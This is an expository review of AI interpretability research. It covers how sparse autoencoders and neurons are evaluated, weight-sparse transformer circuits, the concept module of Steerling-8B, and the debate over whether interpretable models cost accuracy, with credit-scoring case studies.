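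The remaining tests can distinguish very different SAEs, but often not similar ones. Chanin trained four variants of one design, three times each. Only seven of 34 metrics reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several others, a different variant scored best in each round of training. If a paper reports a slightly higher score for a new SAE trained only once, the difference may therefore be due to chance. The most reliable test used the 113 classification tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues assembled, whereas its original version used five datasets.

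Benchmark scores also don't show whether another training run would find the same features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5 million to 50 million tokens and compared them with full versions trained on 500 million. Even with 5 million tokens, reconstruction and classification scores were close to those of the full version, and label scores were sometimes higher. But for one SAE on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the features learned from 5 million tokens closely matched a feature in the full version. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

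So two SAEs can have nearly the same scores and mostly different features. This matters when a researcher claims that a network "has a feature" for something like deception, since a second SAE might not contain it. Ghosh and colleagues also describe earlier research that partly defends SAEs. It found that features that change from run to run contribute little to reconstruction and fall within groups of directions that do recur, so the SAEs may be dividing the same space in different ways. That would be reassuring about the dictionary as a whole, but someone reading one label still can't be sure that the feature would reappear if the SAE were retrained.

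Image models have a similar problem. Chiaburu and colleagues checked their label score in a user survey, then compared it with the usual measures of SAE quality, including reconstruction, sparsity and how much the dictionary's directions overlap. These measures didn't correlate with the label score or with one another, so sparser dictionaries weren't generally easier to understand.

### Measuring neurons by what they do

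The 2023 comparison also covered neurons, and several studies from 2026 conclude that researchers had underrated them. Part of the disagreement is about which numbers count as neurons. Most of a language model's neurons are in blocks called MLPs. Each neuron produces one activation, multiplies it by a fixed output vector, and adds the result to the model's running total. Some earlier comparisons with SAEs instead used the numbers in the block's combined output. Each of those numbers mixes contributions from every neuron in the block, so there was little reason to expect any one of them to have a clear meaning.

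Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measured how much this matters for tracing circuits. A circuit is a small set of units that accounts for one behavior of a model. Theirs was choosing the right verb, such as "does" and not "do" after "The athlete that the managers like". They ranked all the units in the language model Llama 3.1 8B by their estimated influence on this choice, kept the top ones and replaced the rest with their average activations. They then calculated

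faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with every unit averaged) ÷ (full model's score − score with every unit averaged)

where the score is how strongly the model prefers the right verb. If the full model scored 4, the circuit 3.6 and the fully averaged model 0, the circuit's faithfulness would be 0.9. They also ran the reverse test, averaging only the circuit's units, which should destroy the preference.

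Circuits made of actual neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the blocks' outputs. SAE features still had a small advantage, but it disappeared when the researchers estimated each unit's influence with a better method. With that method, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect results. On this task, the earlier gap between neurons and SAEs came almost entirely from how researchers had measured neurons.

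However, a small circuit isn't necessarily easy to interpret, and the verb task uses only four simple sentence patterns. Arora and colleagues offer some evidence that groups of neurons can be interpreted, using a task that asks for the capital of the state containing a given city. They found small groups of neurons that represented intermediate steps, such as getting from the city to its state, and could change the model's answer by adjusting those neurons.

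Researchers may also have misjudged neurons by looking only at the texts that activate them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel, and makes the word "John" more likely in both cases. The mixture seems arbitrary without looking at the neuron's output, and an automatic description based on its activating texts doesn't mention the name.

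In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This shows that neurons' outputs are cleaner than their inputs, but it does not show that each neuron has one meaning. An auditor who sees the "John" neuron activate still doesn't know whether the model is representing hacking or scripture. Facts were also spread across neurons, so making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many of them, although most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

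Neurons in many current models can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, treats the two signs as separate units, called "poles". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

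These percentages aren't directly comparable. A neuron with one meaning when positive and another when negative would count against the older figure but add two clean units to the newer one. The result also depends on how far into the weak activations a rater looks and on what the rater counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A rater might count that as one job that grew or as two jobs. Cammarata acknowledges that the number depends on such choices and offers it only as a rough guide.

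The changes in measurement don't fully explain the low scores from 2023. Bricken and colleagues rated neuron activations, not block outputs, and those activations could never be negative, so scoring positive and negative values separately would have made no difference. The model itself probably mattered too. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1, an image model known for its hard-to-interpret neurons, with newer design features but the same size and data. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. In older networks, single neurons can still be harder to interpret than combinations of neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, another early image model, single neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, which are the combinations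 that capture the most variation.

A blinded rating of neurons and SAE features from the same modern model would be the most direct way to measure how much of the original gap remains.

### How many neurons a reader would need

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, AI agents experimented on neurons in another Qwen model and then wrote descriptions of them. A language model given only a description could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. The comparison was with random text, which makes the test lenient in the same way as the label scores for SAEs. The agents could also write passages that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which is harder to do with a vague description. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*,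 the blogger testingthewaters (2026) questions whether such findings hold outside the texts used to measure them, which matters because people most want to know what a model will do in unfamiliar situations.

Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied. The model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that someone interpreting the model could ignore most neurons at any given moment.

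The remaining share can still contain a very large number of neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model had to keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. At ten seconds per neuron, a person would need 33 days without sleep to read the descriptions for one token. A person therefore could not check the model even if every neuron were perfectly labelled, but might be able to check a circuit of 200 neurons for one narrow behavior.

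SAEs reduce this number, but it is still too large for a person to read through. An SAE with 160 active features for each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers would give a reader about 4,200 labels per token, which would take nearly 12 hours to read. The reader would also miss whatever the SAEs fail to reconstruct, which was 15% of the variation in the layer that Korznikov and colleagues studied most.

### What SAEs can still do

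The main argument for SAEs is that they can suggest concepts nobody thought to look for. Peng and colleagues make this argument in response to the comparisons with probes. Neurons can do some of this too, without extra training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behavior about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in modified models.

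A network has a fixed number of neurons, but researchers can choose the size of an SAE's dictionary, training a small one for a coarse view of the network or a large one for finer distinctions. Bricken and colleagues also found similar features in different models, which is hard to explain if the features are only artifacts of one SAE.

Training SAEs for longer might widen their lead over random baselines. Korznikov's SAEs were trained on 500 million tokens, while Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion data points and found that more data made features sharper. Ghosh and colleagues' results also suggest that features become more reproducible with more data. Newer designs might also help, but so far the evidence is mixed. TopK was far better than its rivals at finding planted features, yet on Gemma's activations its partly random versions came close to the ordinary version, as they did for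 the other designs.

Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new SAE train the three baselines alongside it, on the same data and several times if possible, and report the gap on each test. The extra work would be small given how much papers conclude from those tests.

How much these doubts matter depends on how someone uses a feature. A newspaper that uses an SAE to find out what attracts clicks can test each feature against click counts, so a meaningless feature only wastes a test. A loan officer who reads a list of active features as the reasons for a refusal has no such test, and if a label is wrong, or the feature wouldn't appear in a second training run, the officer may give the applicant a reason that had nothing to do with the decision.

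## Language models trained to be interpretable

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on a finished network, then have to check whether its features match what the network does. In two recent projects, researchers instead trained the network itself to be interpretable and compared it with ordinary neural networks. OpenAI trained models with so few connections that people can trace some of them by hand. Steerling-8B, from Guide Labs, expresses its output as a sum over concepts, some of which have names.

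### Training with most weights at zero

A transformer, the standard design for language models, alternates between attention layers, which copy information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process each token separately. Nearly all the weights in an ordinary transformer are nonzero, so each neuron depends on thousands of numbers and affects thousands more. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the result as "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher".

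In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. A neuron with only a few connections has less room to mix unrelated concepts. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They reduced the number kept over roughly the first half of training, until about one weight in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. At that level, a matrix connecting 2,048 inputs to 2,048 outputs would keep about 4,200 of its 4.2 million weights.

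### Isolating a circuit

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations. In one, the model has to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it. Their program gives a switch to every neuron and every channel (one of the numbers that layers pass to each other). Turning a switch off freezes the neuron or channel at its average value over the training data, so it no longer responds to the input. A second round of training then adjusts only the switches, to keep both the errors and the number of active parts low. The target is a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The parts still switched on make up the circuit, and the nonzero weights connecting them are its edges. The paper's main measure of interpretability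 is the average number of edges across the tasks.

Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in ordinary models that were equally good at predicting code. The circuits were also necessary for the tasks, because performance collapsed when the researchers switched off only the circuit.

The circuit for quotation marks has nine edges. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head later in the model uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model writes.

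Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It estimates the list's nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02. Gao and colleagues therefore expected that a long enough nested list would make the model choose the wrong number of brackets, and it did. Long lists also caused this error in ordinary models of similar ability. The correct prediction is better evidence of understanding than a low edge count, because the researchers used what they had learned from the circuit to find a mistake.

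### How readable a small circuit is

Someone has to work out what the parts of a nine-edge circuit do before it explains anything. This took a researcher about a day per circuit for three circuits, which the team picked because they looked simple. The work included removing leftover parts by hand and changing activations to test the descriptions. At that rate, one person would need about a working month for all 20 tasks, each a choice between two snippets of code. The only evidence that people can follow these circuits comes from the people who traced them.

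The edge count leaves out a circuit's connections to the rest of the model. The main parts of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections, only nine of which matter for the task, and some of these parts respond to other things in ordinary code. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and the researchers' description also omits 59 smaller components with another 1,217. The researchers think the bracket circuit would be hard to trace for someone who didn't already know which task it performs, which would be a problem for an auditor looking for behavior that nobody has thought to test.

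Gao and colleagues acknowledge that circuit size doesn't fully capture what people mean by interpretability. They add that freezing parts of the model at their average values is an imperfect test of what a circuit does, and that in harder tasks the model still spreads some concepts over several parts that also have other functions.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines single weights instead of circuits. It finds that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. It also counts weights of zero as trivially interpretable. If 999 of every 1,000 weights are zero, nearly the whole model is interpretable by that count before any weight has been explained, so the result for nonzero weights is the informative one. The paper notes that a single weight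 can contribute to many circuits in different ways, so explaining it in one context may not be enough.

### The price of sparsity

Gao and colleagues plot each model's prediction error against the size of its circuits, treating smaller circuits as more interpretable. If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Among these models, though, a wider one with the same number of nonzero weights has both smaller circuits and better predictions.

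So far this has worked only for very small models. The researchers have not managed to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights, thousands of times as many. Training a sparse model on more text improves its predictions but usually makes the circuits larger.

Comparing circuit sizes in sparse and ordinary models that predict equally well hides the main drawback of the sparse models. A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in both training and use, to reach the same ability as an ordinary one. The researchers expect better training methods and software to reduce this gap, but they doubt that sparse models will ever be as efficient as ordinary ones.

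When leogao (2025) announced the paper on the Alignment Forum, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method could scale to larger circuits, such as those behind a model's high-level goals. The paper offers two partial answers. Researchers could build interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3 and look for patterns that recur in larger ones. They could also study only a narrow but important behavior, such as deception, by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two.

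Early tests of the bridges were encouraging. The researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to write the other mark. A similar edit on a second task had a weaker effect. A sparse model used this way approximates the model researchers care about, and they still have to check that the two work alike.

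### Steerling-8B's concept module

Steerling-8B is much larger than OpenAI's sparse models. It has about 8 billion weights, most of them in an ordinary dense network. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) describes it as the first interpretable model that can trace any token it writes to the input, to concepts a person can understand and to its training data. In June 2026, Guide Labs introduced Clarity, a product that gives users access to the model, so the company has a commercial interest in these claims.

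The design comes from concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced for classifiers in 2020. A loan network with a bottleneck would first estimate concepts such as "unstable income" and then predict default from those estimates alone. A fixed list of concepts can't capture everything a language model needs to write text, so Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, also let other information through.

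The main body of the network, which has 32 layers, produces a list of 4,096 numbers, h, for each token. An ordinary language model would turn h directly into a score for every word it might write. Steerling first passes h to a concept module, which estimates how strongly each of 33,732 known concepts is present. Every concept has its own direction, also a list of 4,096 numbers, and the module adds up these directions in proportion to its estimates. It then does the same for 101,196 unknown concepts, which the model forms during training and which start out without names. The remainder is whatever these two sums fail to capture:

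h = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

The model's final step is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, so each word's score splits into the same three parts. Each concept part splits further into one contribution per concept.

### Why the sum is always exact

The contributions of the known concepts, the unknown concepts and the remainder always add up to the model's actual score, because the remainder is defined as the score minus the other two. Suppose the score for the word "Paris" is 5. If the known concepts contribute 2 and the unknown ones 1.5, the remainder is 1.5. If the module wrongly estimated the known concepts' contribution as 10, the remainder would be −6.5 and the total would still be 5. An exact sum therefore doesn't show that the module got the concepts right. Researchers could get an equally exact sum by attaching a sparse autoencoder to the last layer of an ordinary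 model and counting the autoencoder's error as the remainder.

Steerling's training gives its concepts a chance of being meaningful. The module learns to predict which concepts are present in passages that Madsen and colleagues labeled. They also randomly drop the remainder during training so that the model learns to rely on it less.

The sum also covers only a late stage of the computation. It can show that a concept about French cities added 2 to the score for "Paris", but not how the 32 layers below computed that French cities were relevant. The concept module has only 4% of the model's parameters, and under the same design its share would fall below 1% in a frontier model. A person reading the sum is like the loan officer who could add up Claude's ten answers but couldn't follow how Claude reached them.

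Madsen and colleagues describe inherent interpretability as a guarantee for particular questions about an output and write that it "does not mean total mechanistic transparency". To trace an output to training data, the system retrieves training passages that resemble it, but they do not claim that those passages caused the output.

### The share that runs through unknown concepts

To measure how much of a prediction the concepts account for, Madsen and colleagues use absolute values:

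concept contribution = (|known| + |unknown|) ÷ (|known| + |unknown| + |remainder|)

In the "Paris" example, this is (2 + 1.5) ÷ (2 + 1.5 + 1.5) = 0.7. Steerling's average is 0.876 for the base model and 0.893 for the version trained to follow instructions.

This measure counts known and unknown concepts together. A model could score 0.89 with 0.80 from known concepts and 0.09 from unknown ones, or the reverse. The first would be far more useful to someone who wants to read the reasons for an output. The final version of Steerling uses at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts per token. This gives some reason for concern, since up to 80% of the entries in an explanation may have had no name when training ended. Researchers can name them afterwards, but those names would need the same checks as the labels on sparse autoencoder features.

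Large contributions can also cancel out. If the known concepts add 10 to a score and the unknown ones subtract 10, the formula counts 20 points of contribution even though the net effect is zero. Reporting a separate share for known concepts, and how often they cancel out with unknown ones, would answer much of this objection.

The split between known and unknown concepts is also imperfect. Madsen and colleagues measure the statistical overlap between the two, where lower is better, and it rose from 1.55 in the base model to 2.86 after instruction training. They also warn that a concept can encode more than its label describes, so a concept labeled "sports" might also encode gender. Its contribution to the score would still be exact.

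Removing the remainder would force everything through the concepts. The researchers tried this on a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test that asks for the most sensible of four endings to a passage, fell from about 36% to 31%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost almost half of its advantage over chance, and the researchers kept the remainder for this reason. Without the remainder, the model could still use unknown concepts, so the result doesn't show how much accuracy it would lose by relying only on named ones.

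### How people judged the concept labels

Guide Labs built its list of concepts with a language model, Mistral Small 3.1, which wrote about 500 million tags for 44 million short passages. Software grouped similar tags, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog", and Mistral named each group. After filtering and merging, 33,732 concepts remained. A smaller model then labeled all the training text with these concepts.

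A language model can write a convincing name for a meaningless group, so Madsen and colleagues tested the names on people. For each concept, they listed the words that were unusually common in passages tagged with it. They ranked the words by

lift = frequency in tagged passages ÷ frequency in all passages

If "ballot" is one word in 500 in passages about state elections but one in 50,000 overall, its lift is 100.

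Nine people saw only word lists for 100 concepts from different fields. They suggested a name for each list and rated from 1 to 5 whether the words formed a recognizable concept. Of these ratings, 55% were 4 or 5 and 17% were 1 or 2. Eight people then rated how well different names fitted the word lists for 34 of the concepts. They didn't know where each name came from and didn't rate names they had suggested themselves.

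| Source of the name | Average fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Mistral's label | 3.98 |
| Another participant | 3.50 |
| Concept with a similar label | 2.72 |
| Neighboring concept in the same subject area | 2.08 |

Mistral's names outscored those written by people by about 0.5 points when the word list was coherent and by 0.2 when it was not, which suggests that raters weren't simply rewarding fluent wording. This is good evidence that a language model can name such groups as well as people can. But the 34 concepts are only 0.1% of the library, and the researchers say the study validates the labeling method, not every label.

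The study also tested word lists from the training text rather than Steerling's use of the concepts. To test Steerling itself, the researchers asked Mistral to rate how well each concept's label matches the words that the concept makes more likely. The final version averaged 3.81 out of 5, which is encouraging, but Mistral had written the labels it was judging. No one in either test had to predict what Steerling would write or find a mistake in its reasons.

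Changing the concepts while the model writes gives more direct evidence. The researchers strengthened one concept at a time, and Mistral rated the text from 0 to 2 on how clearly it expressed the concept and on its quality. The base model scored 1.25 for the concept and 1.06 for quality. An earlier version had scored only 0.03 for the concept without intervention, so the concepts usually do push the text in the direction of their labels. Describing the concept in a prompt had a weaker effect but produced much better text, with that earlier version scoring 0.91 for the concept and 1.59 for quality.

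Guide Labs also hopes that people will use the concepts to correct the model. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), an outside study that used Steerling's concept layer, reports that mechanistic methods could not correct a language model's errors even though the model's internal representations were nearly perfect. Knowing which concepts contributed to a bad output may therefore not be enough to fix it.

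### What Steerling gives up in accuracy

Madsen and colleagues trained models of several sizes with and without the concept module. Some generated text from left to right, like most language models, and others filled in blanks within blocks of text, as Steerling does. The researchers conclude that the module adds a small fixed offset rather than a penalty that grows with scale.

Their fitted curves show no sign of a growing penalty. With 100 times as much computation, loss falls by about 24% in the ordinary left-to-right models and 28% in those with concepts. For Steerling's design, the figures are 22% without concepts and 28% with them. The researchers caution that this comparison probably overstates how well the concept models scale, because all of them use the same large library, which hurts the smallest ones most. In a model whose main body has 10 million parameters, the concept module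 accounts for 89% of the total, so part of the faster improvement comes from the smallest models performing unusually poorly.

The evidence also covers a narrower range than the paper's "three orders of magnitude" suggests. In the paired comparison, the largest computing budget was about 17 times the smallest for the ordinary models and 31 times for the concept models. Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much computation as the largest budget in that comparison, and it has no ordinary counterpart. The paper's preferred curve predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72, which is slightly worse than predicted but fairly close for such a long extrapolation.

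The only comparison at full size is with other companies' models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The table shows average scores on seven benchmarks for the base versions and six for the versions trained to follow instructions, and the two sets of benchmarks partly overlap.

| Model | Base version | Instruction version |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
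| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues describe Steerling's base model as within about 10% of its peers on average, which matches the table, where the peers average 57.8. The instruction versions of the peers average 45.4, and Steerling's is 26% below that. Steerling's base model leads Llama 2's only because of one test of grade-school math, where Steerling scored 44.4 after extra training on mathematical text and Llama 2 scored 13.1.

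These gaps don't isolate the effect of the concept module, because the peers also had more computation and different data. Those differences could make Steerling's design look worse than it is. The researchers also report mistakes that had little to do with concepts, such as hiding too much of the text late in training and including too little math and code. They corrected for some of this in a later stage, which raised the average on their own set of seven benchmarks by about ten points. But the extra computation may not explain the whole gap. To separate the causes, someone would have to train the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same data without the concept module. Steerling's main training run took about 161,000 GPU-hours, and this baseline would take roughly as many.

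## How the baseline changes the measured cost of interpretability

Nobody has trained a version of Steerling-8B without its concept module, so we can only guess how much the module reduces accuracy. For tabular data such as bank records, training the comparison model often takes minutes, and many papers report how much less accurate an interpretable model is. But within one paper, that gap can vary by a factor of thirty, depending on which row of the results table is used as the interpretable model.

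### Two ways to get the cost wrong

Let A be the accuracy of the best available model and H the accuracy of the best model that its intended readers can check. The cost of interpretability is

cost = A − H

The cost can't be negative. If the most accurate model is also checkable, A and H are equal and the cost is zero.

Researchers don't know A or H. They know the accuracy a of the complex model they trained and the accuracy b of the baseline they called interpretable, and they report a − b. This differs from the true cost by

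(a − b) − (A − H) = (H − b) − (A − a)

The term H − b depends on the baseline. If people can check the baseline but the researchers chose it badly or didn't tune it, b is lower than H and the reported cost is too high. The bank's reported cost was 0.05 too high because nobody ran the additive model that would have scored 0.83. If nobody can check the baseline, as with the bank's boosted trees, b can be higher than H, which makes the reported cost too low.

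The term A − a depends on the complex model. Suppose the bank's network scored 0.85 on default settings but a better model would have reached 0.87. The true cost is 0.87 − 0.83 = 0.04. A paper that compared the untuned network with the logistic regression would report 0.07, because the weak baseline adds 0.05 and the weak network subtracts 0.02. The two errors partly cancel, so a plausible figure is not evidence that either model was a good choice.

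### One paper with several costs

Dervovic and colleagues, who surveyed AI professionals about reading logistic regressions, also tested eight models on 24 credit and bankruptcy datasets. They scored the models by AUC (also called AUROC), where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. They included boosted trees (XGBoost) as "an effective upper bound" to illustrate the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The table shows how far some of the other models scored below XGBoost, based on a type of median across the datasets.

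| Model | AUC lost compared with boosted trees |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on raw features | 0.340 |
| Additive risk model, linearised | 0.013 |
| Additive risk model | 0.011 |
| Boosted trees with fixed directions | 0.002 |

The researchers use their knowledge of lending to restrict the signs of the logistic regression's weights, so that more delinquencies, for example, can only raise the predicted risk. The additive risk model is also a logistic regression with such restrictions, but it first divides each numerical feature into ranges, usually five, so it can learn a series of steps for each feature instead of a straight line. The boosted trees in the last row have similar restrictions on direction.

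A reader who takes the top row as the interpretable baseline will conclude that interpretability lowers the score by 0.340, or about two-thirds of the distance between guessing and a perfect score. With the additive risk model as the baseline, the drop is 0.011, 31 times smaller. The raw scores help explain the difference.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Additive risk model | Linearised version | Boosted trees |
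|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese credit | 0.934 | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.938 |
| German credit | 0.757 | 0.779 | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| FICO credit lines | 0.756 | 0.796 | 0.796 | 0.793 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.561 | 0.859 | 0.859 | 0.859 |
| Lending Club, one slice | 0.500 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.998 |

Thirteen of the 24 datasets are slices of the same Lending Club data. On seven of these slices, the logistic regression scores exactly 0.5000, the score of a model that gives every borrower the same risk. Dervovic and colleagues presume that the logistic regression does poorly because it is simple. That can't be the main reason on these slices, because the additive risk model is also a logistic regression and scores 0.997 on the slice in the table.

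The Lending Club data are also unusually easy. The features include how much the borrower has repaid and how much money the lender later recovered, which nobody knows when deciding on a loan. Almost any working model should beat guessing with these features, so a score of exactly 0.5 suggests that training failed, perhaps because some of the raw columns contain small counts and others large sums of money. Preparing the features properly would probably have removed most of the 0.340 gap. The logistic regression loses only 0.037 to the boosted trees on the FICO data and 0.004 on the Japanese data, where it beats the additive risk model.

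The boosted trees may also be too weak. Dervovic and colleagues had limited computing power, so they didn't tune any of their models, and they set the boosted trees to 50 trees with two questions each. On the German and FICO data, the additive risk model scores slightly higher than this "upper bound", which would make the measured cost of interpretability negative. Either the difference is noise or the boosted trees were not the best available model.

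Each tree applies only two tests to each applicant, so it can be rewritten as a sum of terms with at most two features each. The ensemble therefore has the same form as an additive model with pairwise interactions. As a result, the comparison can't show how much accuracy a model might gain by combining three or more features.

People may not be able to check the additive risk model. The Lending Club data have about 100 features, so with five ranges for most of them, the model has several hundred weights, too many for a loan officer to review in ten minutes. For a model the officer could check, the cost of interpretability is probably well below 0.340 and may be above 0.011, but the paper includes no model small enough to narrow this down.

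### The case that the trade-off is a myth

Rudin's claim that the trade-off is a myth applies mainly to structured data with meaningful features, such as a borrower's income and number of late payments. Rudin writes that for these data there is often no significant difference between complex models and much simpler ones "after preprocessing". The failed logistic regression used raw features, so it doesn't contradict this claim. In Rudin's electrical-grid project, the accuracy of different algorithms on a fixed dataset varied by at most 1%.

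Rudin also compares COMPAS, the proprietary model of repeat offending, with a list of three rules. The rules predict an arrest within two years for

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses
- anyone with more than three prior offenses

Rudin reports that COMPAS and the three-rule model are equally accurate, although COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each person. A judge can check the three rules against a defendant's record in less than a minute. Court staff have to enter the facts for COMPAS, and typing errors seem to be common. If 1% of entries are wrong, about 73% of defendants (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) have at least one error. Many of these errors may not matter, but a test on clean data could still overstate how accurate COMPAS is in practice.

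Beyond these individual cases, Rudin argues that a dataset usually allows many models that are about equally accurate. Suppose many of the bank's defaults follow a job loss that doesn't appear in its records. No model can predict those defaults, so a complicated model gains little from its extra detail, and very different models end up with similar scores. If the set of good models is large and varied, it may well include one simple enough to check. H would then be close to A.

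This is a good reason to look for a simple, accurate model, but it doesn't prove that one exists. A large set of accurate models could consist entirely of complicated ones. Even if the set includes a simple model, researchers may not be able to find it in a reasonable time.

The argument is weaker when the outcome is predictable but the pattern is intricate, as with the letters in Breiman's tests, because fewer models will predict well. Images and text also lack meaningful columns. The brightness of one pixel is almost no help in telling whether a photograph shows a dog, so a short list of rules about pixels won't work.

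Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought large gains in computer vision, but argues that researchers can build some forms of interpretability into these networks without losing accuracy. One of Rudin's examples is a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs. A person can judge whether the matching parts are similar but can't follow how the network calculated the similarity, so this network meets a weaker standard than the three rules do. An image model that a person could fully check would probably still lose a lot of accuracy.

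### The case for a real gap

Other researchers argue that interpretable models do lose accuracy on some kinds of data. Seet and colleagues write that additive models perform worse when the outcome depends mostly on interactions among many features. For the lamp with two switches, an additive model with a separate curve for each switch can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly. Adding a term for the pair of switches fixes this, but a model of real data may need many such terms.

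Seet and colleagues also write that additive models remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, especially when there are few records. They add that gradient-boosted trees generally outperform deep networks on such data. A paper that uses a deep network as its best model for tabular data may therefore understate the cost of interpretability, even if its interpretable baseline is good.

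Both sides can be right, because Rudin denies only that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is necessary. A particular bank can't tell from an average over many datasets whether it faces that trade-off. The average accuracy loss will be low if most of the datasets are noisy and have simple patterns, and higher if many of them depend on complex interactions.

### What counts as a trade-off

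Some researchers think the argument can't be settled until people say what they mean by interpretability. In *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz say a trade-off requires a choice between two goals that can't both be fully met. The choice must also be hard, meaning that each option is better than the other in some ways. By this definition, the bank faces no trade-off if it finds a checkable model that is as accurate as its network.

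They regard accuracy as relatively easy to measure and interpretability as much harder to define, let alone measure. They propose specifying what the model is for and where people will use it. They argue that researchers can then either find a model that meets both goals or see that one option is clearly better. A bank that has to explain each refusal needs a model that staff can check, while a bank deciding which customers should get a brochure can probably choose the most accurate one.

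Knowing a model's purpose often helps, but it may not remove every hard choice. A hospital might want to detect as many cases of a disease as possible and also have doctors catch the model's mistakes. It would still have to know how many cases the interpretable model would miss and how many mistakes the doctors would catch.

### Testing people as well as models

To find out, researchers have to measure both accuracy and what people can do with each model. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, measured both for two public policy problems. One was to predict which Portuguese students would fail their final year, so that a school could offer them tutoring. The other was to predict which houses in King County, Washington, were worth at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could decide which ones to inspect.

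They tuned each type of model over a large range of settings and measured overall accuracy. They also assumed that the school or the tax office could act on only a quarter of cases, so they measured precision (the share of flagged cases that were flagged correctly) among the quarter with the highest scores.

| Model | Students: accuracy | Students: precision | Houses: accuracy | Houses: precision |
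|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Random forest | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Linear regression | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Decision tree | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.78 |

In overall accuracy, the best complex model was only 0.01 ahead of the best interpretable one on both problems. In precision, the gap was zero for students but 0.07 for houses. The gap therefore depends on the measure, and a tax office that can inspect only a quarter of houses should care more about the gap in precision. The gap also depends on the baseline. If the decision tree had been the only baseline for students, the gap in precision would have been 0.19 instead of zero.

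Bell and colleagues then recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in real estate. Each person saw one interpretable model and one black box. The interpretable model was either a decision tree, shown as a diagram, or a linear regression, shown as a formula. The black box was a random forest, with or without SHAP scores. Everyone also saw which features mattered most to the model overall. For each model, participants predicted how it would classify one student or house, and then named its most important feature.

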